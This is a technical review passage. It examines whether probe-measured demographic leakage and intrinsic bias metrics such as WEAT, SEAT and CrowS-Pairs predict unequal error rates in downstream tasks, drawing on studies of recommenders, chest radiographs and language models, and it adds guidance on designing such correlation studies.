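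Fine-tuning on biographies can change how a model represents biographies without changing how it represents a sentence about a developer and a designer. A probe on such sentences then measures representations that the occupation head never receives. Orgad and Belinkov conclude that researchers should measure leakage on data closely related to the model's task. This matters when a vendor reports a low probe score from a standard benchmark and a customer uses the model on quite different text.

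The stronger figures should also be treated with caution. All the models were trained on four versions of the data, so they form four clusters, and differences between clusters can produce a high *r*² even when there is no relation within them. Sufficiency also depends heavily on the make-up of the test set. For one classifier, it was 1.94 on the original test biographies, 0.74 after Orgad and Belinkov repeated examples to balance the genders, and 9.15 when they discarded examples instead. The sum of TPR gaps changed little, from 2.35 to 2.41 and 2.38, because each rate is calculated within one gender and one occupation. The *r*² of 0.449 with the TPR gaps is therefore more dependable than the result for sufficiency.

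### Recommender systems

In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) studied systems that compress the list of films a user likes into a vector and use it to recommend 40 more. Researchers often judge such a system fair if a probe can't predict the user's gender or age from the vector. Vassøy and colleagues asked whether the two gender or age groups then also get similar recommendations.

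The study used two probes to infer a user's group from the list of films recommended to them. One is a neural network. The other calculates the minority group's share of each film's audience and takes the median across the list, so a list of films that mostly women watch suggests that the user is a woman. The data came from MovieLens, with about 6,000 users, and from thousands of synthetic datasets in which the researchers controlled how far the two groups' tastes overlapped.

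The MovieLens experiments tested each system at many strengths of debiasing. The probes on the recommendations approached an AUROC of 0.5 when the probe on the vectors was still at about 0.6. Erasure beyond that point had no measurable benefit for the recommendations and would probably have made them less accurate. Two debiasing methods with the same probe score on the vectors could differ in how much their recommendations revealed about the user's group. One method edits the user's list of films and the other filters the vector. Which one gave more equal recommendations for a given level of leakage depended on how different the groups' tastes were.

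The two AUROCs were much more closely related when the system stayed the same and the data changed. For a system with no debiasing, the AUROC from the films' audience shares rose almost linearly with the AUROC from the vectors as the groups' tastes moved apart. The strength of the relation can therefore depend heavily on what the comparison varies.

Theory predicts some relation here, because the outcome is parity of recommendations, which resembles demographic parity, and the performance of the best possible probe on the vectors limits how far the recommendations can depart from parity. Vassøy and colleagues did not test whether the system served both groups equally well. That outcome would be closer to a TPR gap, and overall leakage does not limit it in the same way.

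Vassøy and colleagues also use a probe to measure outcomes, and it can miss differences. In a simple test where an AUROC of about 0.6 was achievable, their neural network routinely failed to beat 0.5 once they added noise. Some of the recommendations that appeared equal may therefore not have been. None of their systems reached an AUROC of 0.5 on the vectors, although other researchers have reported this result. They explain that those researchers usually tested on users in the training data, whose gender the system can learn to hide individually, or used a probe that had overfitted. Vassøy and colleagues tested only on new users.

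### A strong correlation in chest radiographs

The best evidence for a relation between leakage and unequal error rates comes from medicine. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on a large set of American chest radiographs, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training algorithm, its settings and the random seed. The algorithms included ordinary training, reweighting methods and two adversarial methods that remove group information. They then froze each network's encoder and trained a new head to predict the patient's age group, race or sex.

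For each combination of diagnosis and attribute, they correlated the AUROC of this probe with the gap between two groups' error rates. For a disease, the error was a missed case, so the gap is the same size as the TPR gap. For the label "no finding", the error was declaring a sick patient healthy.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
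| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The design avoids several problems in the earlier studies. All the points in each correlation share a task, an attribute and a dataset, and the different debiasing algorithms and settings give them a wide range of leakage. The researchers also excluded networks with a diagnostic AUROC below 0.7. But the correlations cover only five of the sixteen possible combinations, and judging from the reported p-values, each has only about 25 to 35 points. They also don't show that lower leakage caused the smaller gaps, because a training algorithm that puts more weight on a neglected group could reduce both. Yang and colleagues note that a network may encode an attribute without using it.

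They also tested the networks on radiographs from other hospitals. Equality in the original data often did not carry over, and in five of the sixteen combinations, the networks with smaller gaps on the original data had larger gaps at the other hospitals. The networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at the new hospitals. If that holds more widely, developers who can't test a network where it will be used have a reason to prefer low leakage, even when it doesn't affect fairness on the original data.

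Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used radiographs from the same hospital. They left pretrained image encoders unchanged and trained linear heads for ten findings. They found almost no relation between how well a linear probe could predict a patient characteristic and how much the diagnostic AUROC fell after they removed that characteristic linearly and retrained the head.

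Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, and removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop for any characteristic. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding among the patients. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the differences between the sexes or age groups. Across encoders, greater reliance on race did not correspond to a larger racial gap, and one of the two encoders that relied on race the most had the smallest gap.

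The two studies differ in how they trained the encoders and which outcomes they measured, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Yang and colleagues trained the encoders on the diagnosis, which could strengthen or weaken a demographic shortcut. Kim and colleagues did not, and only one of the six encoders in their removal tests had previously learned to diagnose chest radiographs. They also compared the groups' AUROCs, each computed within one group. If a head lowers every woman's score by the same amount, the ranking among women and their AUROC stay the same, but more women with the disease fall below the threshold for a diagnosis. Comparing AUROCs can therefore miss the kind of inequality that a gender shortcut would produce.

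### Information encoded and information used

A model encodes an attribute if a probe can predict the attribute from its representations. It uses the attribute if changing that part of the representation changes the output. A probe tests only the first. Testing the second requires an intervention, such as deleting a direction and running the rest of the model unchanged. (Kim and colleagues retrained the head after each deletion, so strictly they measured whether a head needs the attribute, not whether the original head used it.)

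*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe on a language model's internal vectors could identify the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy, yet the name had no effect on the model's replies. Writing style associated with men or women could be predicted with 98.8% accuracy and did affect the replies. Erasing the names' gender would therefore have lowered leakage without changing the model's replies.

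A model's output may even contradict what it encodes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tests models on pictures of workers whose gender is unclear. The models' internal vectors associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but some or most of the models still answered "male" when forced to choose a gender.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured both sides with the same prompts. They gave three open language models sentence openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and had each model continue every opening several times, for 60 continuations per profession. A second model classified each continuation as describing a woman, a man or neither. A profession's expressed bias is

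(women − men) / (all continuations),

which runs from −1 to 1. For the encoded side, they found a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", and measured how far the vector for each prompt lay along it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the professions whose vectors lay furthest towards the female end were those the model most often continued with a woman. For control topics such as diseases and months, the relation was close to zero. Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on over 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias. The expressed bias for electricians shrank from −0.90 to −0.17. The encoded associations weakened only slightly, and their ranking still matched the bias the model had expressed before fine-tuning.

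Deleting the gender direction at every layer of the original model reduced an overall score for how far professions differ in expressed bias from 0.44 to 0.08, which shows that the model had been using the direction. Fine-tuning had brought the score about as low. An instruction to describe people as in the 1950s, with the gender roles of the time, raised the fine-tuned model's score again to 0.39, and deleting the direction reduced it to 0.11. The model was partly just following the instruction when it produced those stereotypes, so the results for ordinary requests are more worrying. Fine-tuning reduced the bias in short texts for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but it did not reduce the bias in bedtime stories.

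Bouchouchi and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found weak correlations because they used different prompts for the two measurements. That may be right, and it fits what happened when Orgad and Belinkov switched datasets. But Bouchouchi and colleagues also correlated the measurements across professions within one model, whereas earlier work compared models. A high correlation across professions means that a model's strongest associations go with its strongest biases, but a model with stronger associations than another need not be more biased. The fine-tuned Llama, for example, kept most of its associations but lost most of its expressed bias in the structured prompts.

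Shan and Mueller instead tried to reduce bias and checked whether the model could still recognize race and gender from names. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a race or gender to each of 400 names, which have a right answer, and to each of 41 professions, where they counted any departure from an even split as bias. They deleted the 100 features per layer that contributed most to the model's answers about names. For race, bias about professions fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%.

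Only the result for race is substantial. The gender result comes from a few professions, such as cook and chief executive, and most professions did not change. Bias by race also grew for some manual jobs, including janitor and carpenter. When Shan and Mueller used the same selection method on predictions of education, bias rose by 75.5% because the model began to give "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Selecting features by their correlation with the labels instead reduced that bias by about 31%. Shan and Mueller also did not run a probe. They inferred recognition from the model's answers, which is a stricter test than a probe of whether the model can still use the information, but does not measure what else its vectors contain.

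Removing an attribute can also make a model less able to avoid bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that training a language model to be unbiased can weaken its representation of race, so that it fails to detect when a request for word associations with "black" and "white" concerns people. Its implicit bias then increases. Here weaker encoding accompanied a worse outcome because the model had been using its representation of race to suppress a stereotype.

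### What a correlation between leakage and gaps needs

A researcher first has to decide what each point in the correlation represents. It might be a trained model, a debiasing method, a dataset, a patient characteristic or an occupation, and the result can differ depending on the choice. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) correlated the gender associations in a model's vectors with the stereotypes in its output, item by item, and found a correlation of 0.55 in one chat model and a weaker match in BERT. A company couldn't use either figure to determine which of two models will treat people more equally. The natural unit for studying erasure is a model trained and erased with particular settings, with everything else held fixed. If the study covers several datasets or tasks, it should compute the correlation within each one before combining them.

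Leakage must also vary enough. Suppose that every 10 points of leakage really do add 1 point to the TPR gap, and that everything else that affects the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If leakage has a standard deviation σ across the models, the expected correlation is

*r* = 0.1σ / √[(0.1σ)² + 1.5²].

When σ is 15 points, *r* is 0.71. When σ is 1 point, which is about the spread among the five leakiest methods on the biographies in Shen and colleagues' study, *r* falls to 0.07, even though the effect of leakage is the same. The simplest remedy is to apply one eraser at many strengths, from none to the point where the task fails, and to keep all the settings instead of only those with the best outcomes.

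A study needs about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. Five seeds of one method are not five independent settings, but averaging over them reduces the random variation in each gap, which would otherwise pull the correlation towards zero.

The leakage score should come from the same population and the same vectors as the outcome, and for TPR gaps it should be conditional on occupation. Orgad and colleagues came close to conditioning on occupation by probing biographies with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, so recognising the occupation did not help the probe predict gender. That may be one reason for their relatively high *r*². Frozen and retrained heads need separate analyses, because the same erased vectors can give very different gaps with each.

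Task accuracy is the remaining difficulty. Strong erasers often damage the task, which can make leakage and the gap fall together even if gender has nothing to do with it. A partial correlation estimates the relation that would remain among equally accurate models:

*r*_LG·A = (*r*_LG − *r*_LA *r*_GA) / √[(1 − *r*_LA²)(1 − *r*_GA²)],

where L is leakage, G the gap and A accuracy. If leakage and the gap have a correlation of 0.6, but their correlations with accuracy are 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.09.

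Adjusting for accuracy can also hide part of the effect under study. If the original head owed some of its accuracy to gender, erasing gender lowers accuracy, and the adjustment removes that part of the effect. It is safer to report the correlation with and without the adjustment, along with separate true positive rates for men and women. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on biographies, accuracy ranged only from 81.7% to 83.7%, so a loss of accuracy can't account for the differences in the gap. That explanation can't be ruled out for the nonlinear erasers that reduced a classifier's accuracy by a third on the same dataset.

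## Studies comparing other intrinsic bias metrics with bias in tasks

A probe score is an intrinsic metric, which measures bias in a model's representations, or in a pretrained model, without using a task. The TPR gap is an extrinsic metric because it is computed from the outputs of a system doing a task. Much of the research on whether intrinsic metrics predict extrinsic ones has used word association tests rather than probes. Those studies disagree with one another as much as the leakage studies do, but they give better evidence about why.

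### The word-embedding association test

The best-known association test, the word-embedding association test (WEAT), is for static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017 to find out whether such vectors reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how readily people pair concepts such as "female" and "family".

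WEAT needs two lists of target words, such as stereotypically male and female jobs, and two lists of attribute words, such as "he, man" and "she, woman". The association of a target word *t* is its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average cosine similarity to the female words. Here is an invented example with four jobs:

| Target word | Average cosine, male words | Average cosine, female words | Association |
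|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Engineer | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Secretary | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The first two jobs average 0.15 and the last two −0.20, a difference of 0.35. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four associations, 0.21, gives the effect size that most papers report, about 1.7. If all four associations shrank to a tenth of their size, the standard deviation would shrink equally and the effect size would still be 1.7, so a real reduction in bias can leave it unchanged.

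A little algebra shows how WEAT relates to a probe. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so the difference of 0.35 equals

*d* · (*m*₁ − *m*₂),

where *d* is the average scaled male vector minus the average scaled female vector, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average scaled vectors of the two job lists. WEAT therefore compares the two lists along a single direction, *d*, which the attribute words fix in advance. A linear probe trained to tell the lists apart can use any direction. If an eraser makes *m*₁ and *m*₂ equal, the difference is zero whichever attribute words the researcher picks. But the difference is also zero whenever *m*₁ − *m*₂ is perpendicular to *d*, and a probe may then still separate the two lists perfectly.

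### Template tests

Language models such as BERT give a word a different vector in each sentence, so researchers measure bias by putting the word into a short template. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) surveys tests of this kind. One of these, the sentence embedding association test (SEAT), inserts words into bland sentences such as "This is the ___" and applies WEAT's formula to the vectors.

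Other tests use the model's predictions instead of its vectors. BERT gives "he" a probability of 61.5% in "___ is a doctor", but "he" may be a likely word in any such sentence. The log probability bias score (LPBS) corrects for this by dividing that probability by the probability of "he" when the occupation is hidden too. It does the same for "she" and compares the logarithms of the two ratios.

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, where one version expresses a stereotype and the other doesn't. The test calculates the probability the model assigns to the words the two sentences share, and counts how often that probability is higher in the stereotyped version. For an unbiased model, this would happen half the time.

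These tests measure associations that a researcher has chosen beforehand, in sentences written for the purpose. They don't train a classifier to recover a person's gender from a text. A model that represented gender and occupation in two separate, unrelated coordinates might therefore get the ideal score of 50% on CrowS-Pairs, even if a probe identified gender without error.

### Static embeddings and two tasks

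In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic comparison of WEAT with bias in tasks. They counted 34 papers from the main conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, and knew of none that had checked whether reducing bias in embeddings reduces bias in the systems built on them.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and then made them less or more biased. One method removed sentences from the training text, such as those pairing "she" with "housekeeper" to reduce bias, or those pairing "he" with "housekeeper" to increase it. The other moved the trained vectors of such word pairs further apart or closer together. They avoided earlier methods that only removed a gender direction, which were known to leave a word's neighbours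 unchanged, because they expected such methods to lower WEAT without affecting the task.

They trained a new task model on each version of the embeddings, keeping the vectors fixed, which corresponds to retraining the head. One task was coreference resolution, tested on WinoBias, and the other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They measured the differences between groups in precision and in recall (also called TPR).

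Across hundreds of models, no relation between WEAT and task bias held in every condition. On coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both measures of task bias for word2vec but none for fastText. On English hate speech, bias in recall rose with WEAT when the vectors had been edited and fell with WEAT when the training text had been edited, so the combined data showed no correlation. On Spanish hate speech against women, no condition showed a positive correlation.

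Even with unmodified embeddings, the direction of the bias depended on the embedding algorithm. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec, trained on the same kind of tweets, it was 4 points lower.

The Spanish experiments also revealed a fault in the metric. An earlier Spanish version of WEAT translated the English lists literally, and almost all its nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammatical gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists that balanced masculine and feminine nouns.

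### Matching the metric to the task

The standard English word lists for WEAT measure different gender biases from the one WinoBias tests. The lists compare career words with family words, and mathematics or science words with arts words, whereas WinoBias tests whether a system links pronouns to stereotypical jobs. An embedding can have one of these biases without the others. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the test data. For WinoBias, they used its male and female jobs, with "he, him" and "she, her" as attributes. For hate speech, they extracted words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group.

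They also produced more data, with 45 versions of the embeddings in each setting. The table gives the rank correlation between WEAT and the difference in F1, measured either between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences or between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. The second type of WinoBias sentence contains grammatical clues to the right answer.

| Word lists | Embedding | WinoBias, type 1 | WinoBias, type 2 | Hate speech |
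|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the test data | word2vec | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| From the test data | fastText | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Career and family | word2vec | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Career and family | fastText | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

When WEAT's word lists matched the bias measured in the coreference task, it predicted very well which embeddings would produce a more biased coreference system. The career and family lists, which resemble those in the original study, had no predictive value. Much of the disagreement between WEAT and coreference bias in the original study may therefore come from measuring two different biases.

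However, the high correlations in the top two rows may partly reflect a better-targeted intervention as well as a better-matched metric. Katô and Miyao modified the embeddings using expanded versions of the same lists. In the top two rows, they directly moved the vectors of jobs relative to pronouns, which would change both WEAT and WinoBias. In the bottom two, they mainly moved other words, so the bias in the coreference systems may have varied less.

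Even when WEAT scores correlate highly with bias in a task, a score of zero doesn't rule out that bias. Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still had an F1 difference of about 0.1 on WinoBias. Katô and Miyao warn that using WEAT in place of the task could lead researchers to underestimate the bias.

Matching the lists did not help with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how much they depend on single words. In WinoBias, the system has to link a pronoun to one of two jobs, much as WEAT compares a pronoun with a job. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to combine many words, and an association between two of them is a poor predictor of its errors. Predicting an occupation from a biography is more like detecting hate speech in this respect.

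Their adapted version of relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) resembles a probe because it trains logistic regression to tell the two attribute lists apart and then applies it to the target words. With matched lists, its correlations with the WinoBias measures were 0.56 to 0.67, lower than WEAT's. Embeddings with similar RNSB scores could differ greatly on the WinoBias measures.

### Language models and unstable metrics

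In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared intrinsic and extrinsic fairness metrics across 19 language models. The two kinds of metric did not reliably correlate, even after the researchers corrected for mismatched metrics, noisy evaluation data and differences in how the extrinsic experiments were set up.

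Nineteen models are too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably. Katô and Miyao also point out that none of the 19 had undergone debiasing, so the study did not show what happens when someone lowers the bias of a given model.

Intrinsic metrics for language models often give conflicting results, too. Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of jobs and calculated each set's bias in BERT with different templates. Templates that carry no obvious information about gender should rank the sets alike, but some of the correlations between them were weak or negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, gave scores with a slightly negative correlation. The results were more consistent with the vector of the inserted word than with BERT's summary vector for the sentence. A metric that changes this much with a template's wording is unlikely to correlate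 well with other measures of bias.

Five language models were then fine-tuned on Bias in Bios, and their gender gaps were compared with their intrinsic scores. Some correlations were strong, particularly with a version of SEAT that uses the inserted word's vector. CrowS-Pairs scores correlated less strongly with the gaps.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because with five models a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in size to be statistically significant, and most of the correlations were negative. Delobelle and colleagues say they expected negative correlations because a higher score on Bias in Bios means more bias. But a higher SEAT score normally means more bias too, so a negative correlation would mean models with stronger stereotypes treated men and women more equally. Delobelle and colleagues conclude that current intrinsic measures do not correlate with unfair allocations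 in tasks, and recommend testing fairness in the task itself.

### When the fine-tuning data matter more

Changing a model before fine-tuning avoids some of the problems of comparing a few ready-made models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to classifiers fine-tuned from it. They used RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

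For occupations, the intrinsic score was a form of LPBS with templates such as "___ works as a nurse". The extrinsic score was women's true positive rate divided by men's. In ordinary RoBERTa, the two scores had a correlation of 0.43 across the 28 occupations, so stereotypes in the pretrained model seemed to carry over to the task.

The experiments pointed to training on the biographies, rather than pretraining, as the main source of the disparities. Steed and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's pretrained weights with random ones, which removed any stereotypes it had learned, and then trained it on the biographies as before. Occupation accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the occupations' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, and the disparities stayed at about the same level. They also tried Sent-debias, which estimates a gender subspace and subtracts each vector's component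 within it. However strong the correction, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly when they were male as when they were female.

The correlation of 0.43 probably has a common cause. Nurses are mostly women in both the pretraining text and the biographies. In a regression over all the experiments, a 10% rise in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the TPR ratio. A reduction in intrinsic bias for nurses as large as the one Sent-debias produced went with a change of only 0.5%.

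Pretraining mattered more in toxicity detection, where a classifier may flag harmless comments because they mention a group. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. A network with random initial weights then lost its original pattern of bias (the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.09), while pretrained RoBERTa largely kept its pattern (0.93). The fine-tuned classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from hostile uses of the word online. Fine-tuning data may therefore outweigh pretraining when they contain plenty of evidence about a group, but leave the effects of pretraining in place when they contain none.

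Steed and colleagues also balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, and the disparities barely changed. But when Orgad and colleagues discarded biographies to balance the genders, the sum of the TPR gaps fell by a third. One likely reason is that Orgad and colleagues' biographies still contained pronouns. Steed and colleagues had deleted pronouns from theirs, so the remaining disparities came from subtler differences that balancing may not affect.

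### Mitigation that hides bias

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, ran association tests and a probe and measured TPR gaps on the same models. They compared the original BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with versions debiased using Sent-debias, Context-debias or counterfactual data augmentation. Context-debias retrains the model to make the vectors of words like "nurse" perpendicular to those of words like "she". Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the pretraining text with the gendered words swapped.

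In BERT, the association tests gave contradictory results. Context-debias greatly reduced bias as measured by SEAT, while Sent-debias increased it. LPBS showed the reverse, so a developer could make either method look successful by choosing the test.

Tokpo and colleagues trained their probe to distinguish the vectors of female words, such as "mother", from those of male words, then applied it to words that are only stereotypically gendered, such as "nurse" and "engineer", in sentences without explicit references to gender. After Sent-debias, the probe was much less confident, but it classified these words more accurately than after either of the other methods. In ALBERT, it was almost as accurate as on the original model. Sent-debias had reduced but not removed the differences between male and female stereotypes, and a classifier trained on the vectors can magnify a small difference.

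None of the three methods alone significantly reduced the TPR gaps on Bias in Bios or toxicity detection. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the task's training data did reduce the gaps, and swapping them in both the pretraining and task data produced the smallest gaps. Tokpo and colleagues suggest that Context-debias may fail because it relies on a fixed list of words, which may be rare or unimportant in the biographies.

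Sent-debias did improve one outcome, significantly reducing how much the classifier's predictions changed when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a test biography. In these tasks, it acts on the vector for the whole text, so it is the closest of the three methods to the erasers that researchers test with probes. This kind of projection can evidently make a classifier respond less to "she" and "he" without narrowing its TPR gaps.

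Tokpo and colleagues also criticise Steed and colleagues for judging Sent-debias by LPBS. They argue that LPBS mainly measures how Sent-debias changes the pronouns, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost its stereotypes about jobs. Their own check weakens this objection, since Sent-debias also had the lowest score on a version of LPBS that predicts the job from the pronoun. The experiment with random weights doesn't depend on Sent-debias.

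### Unlearning stereotypes about money

The clearest evidence that an intrinsic intervention can help comes from newer models. In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3) questions such as "Who are wealthy?" and compared the probabilities of "men" and "women" as answers. They then trained each model to make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other more likely. One additional loss term penalised any difference between the two probabilities, to keep the training from reversing the stereotype. Another loss term kept the model's general behaviour close to the original.

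In Llama-3.1, the difference between the answers to questions about poverty fell from 0.560 to 0.059. The researchers then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal records converted into short sentences. They either trained a new logistic regression on a frozen model's vectors or fine-tuned the model as a classifier. The first set-up trains a new head, so it resembles retraining after erasure rather than using a frozen head. They also tried adding a copy of each training record with the person's sex swapped.

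The table gives the demographic-parity difference for employment:

| Model | Original | Swapped copies | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, new head | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2, new head | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| Phi-3, new head | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.1, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-2, fine-tuned | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
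| Phi-3, fine-tuned | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Unlearning reduced the difference in all six cases and barely changed accuracy. Arzaghi and colleagues highlight an improvement of 82%, the fall from 0.080 to 0.014 in Llama-3.1 when they added unlearning to the swapped copies. Unlearning alone lowered the figure by 15%. The large gain needed both methods and disappeared when they fine-tuned the models.

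Unlearning also reduced the violation of equalised odds for employment and income in all six cases, though usually by a small amount. For credit risk, however, the violation rose from 0.130 to 0.240 in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1, and from 0.094 to 0.141 with Gemma-2's vectors and a new head. Arzaghi and colleagues attribute the less clear results to the small size of the credit dataset. All figures are averages over only three splits of the data into training and test sets.

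Unlearning may have worked better here than debiasing did in the earlier studies because the intervention matched the task. The researchers changed the association between gender and money, and the classifiers had to predict income or employment from records that stated the person's sex. Steed and colleagues, by contrast, used biographies with the explicit signs of gender removed.

The study by Arzaghi and colleagues does not test whether lower leakage makes a classifier fairer. A model can equalise the answers "men" and "women" without losing its representation of gender, and they did not probe for that representation.

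### People in the text and people who use the system

Association tests measure how a model represents words for a group, but the group's members may be affected instead by how well the model handles what they write. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, give a thought experiment in which the two are completely independent.

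A population has four groups, northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, and each message is a single word. Three ordinary words, one negative, one positive and one neutral, each make up a quarter of every group's messages. In the remaining quarter, people complain about another group. Southerners write "northern", northerners write "eastern", and so on. A classifier trained on these messages learns that all four group names are negative and labels every message correctly.

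Suppose an engineer removes the negative association from "northern" to be fair to northerners, and the classifier then labels the word neutral. Its accuracy for northerners stays the same because they never use the word, but it now gets a quarter of southerners' messages wrong.

Debiasing a group's name can improve accuracy for its members only if they use the name more often than others do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it. Democrats on Twitter, for example, mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did. Cabello and colleagues accept that reclaimed slurs are an exception, since group members use them differently.

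They also compared 13 language models, using LPBS and two adaptations of WEAT as the intrinsic scores. For the task, they measured how well each model predicted the words that men and women had chosen to fill blanks in sentences, based on either how often its top prediction matched the person's word or how highly it ranked that word. They report no consistent relation between bias and fairness.

Their published scores mostly support this. Of the six correlations, five lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and the gender gap in ranking, is 0.61, so models with stronger male associations for jobs had larger gaps in favour of men. With 13 models and six comparisons, that correlation could easily be due to chance. But the 95% intervals around the other five are wide enough to include moderate correlations. The gender gaps were also all below 2 percentage points, so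 there was little variation for any metric to predict.

In Bias in Bios, the text describes the same people whose occupations the classifier may fail to recognise. Women's biographies contain "she", "husband" and "mother" more often than men's do, so the in-group affinity assumption holds much better there than in the thought experiment. Changing how a model represents these words could directly raise or lower women's TPR, depending on how the classifier uses them.

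### Which results apply to probe leakage

Probes need to match the task as much as other bias metrics do. For a TPR gap, the equivalent of Katô and Miyao's matched word lists is conditional leakage measured on the head's own inputs. Orgad and Belinkov's probe on WinoBias sentences was similarly mismatched.

Probes use neither templates nor word lists, so they do not share the faults of either. Orgad and colleagues found that a contextual version of WEAT could fail to show bias that compression revealed. A researcher who suspects that a probe has missed something can train a stronger one, but the only comparable check on a WEAT score is to try other word lists.

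How far Steed and colleagues' result applies depends on where the erasure takes place. If someone erases gender from a pretrained model and then fine-tunes the whole model, it can relearn the same associations from the new data, so a probe score from before fine-tuning is weak evidence about the finished classifier. If the erasure is a fixed step just before the head, later training can't restore information that is no longer in the vectors.

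Leakage sets a mathematical limit on demographic-parity differences, and conditional leakage sets one on TPR gaps. The negative results for association tests do not weaken these limits. No comparable theorem connects a WEAT score of zero with equal treatment in a task.
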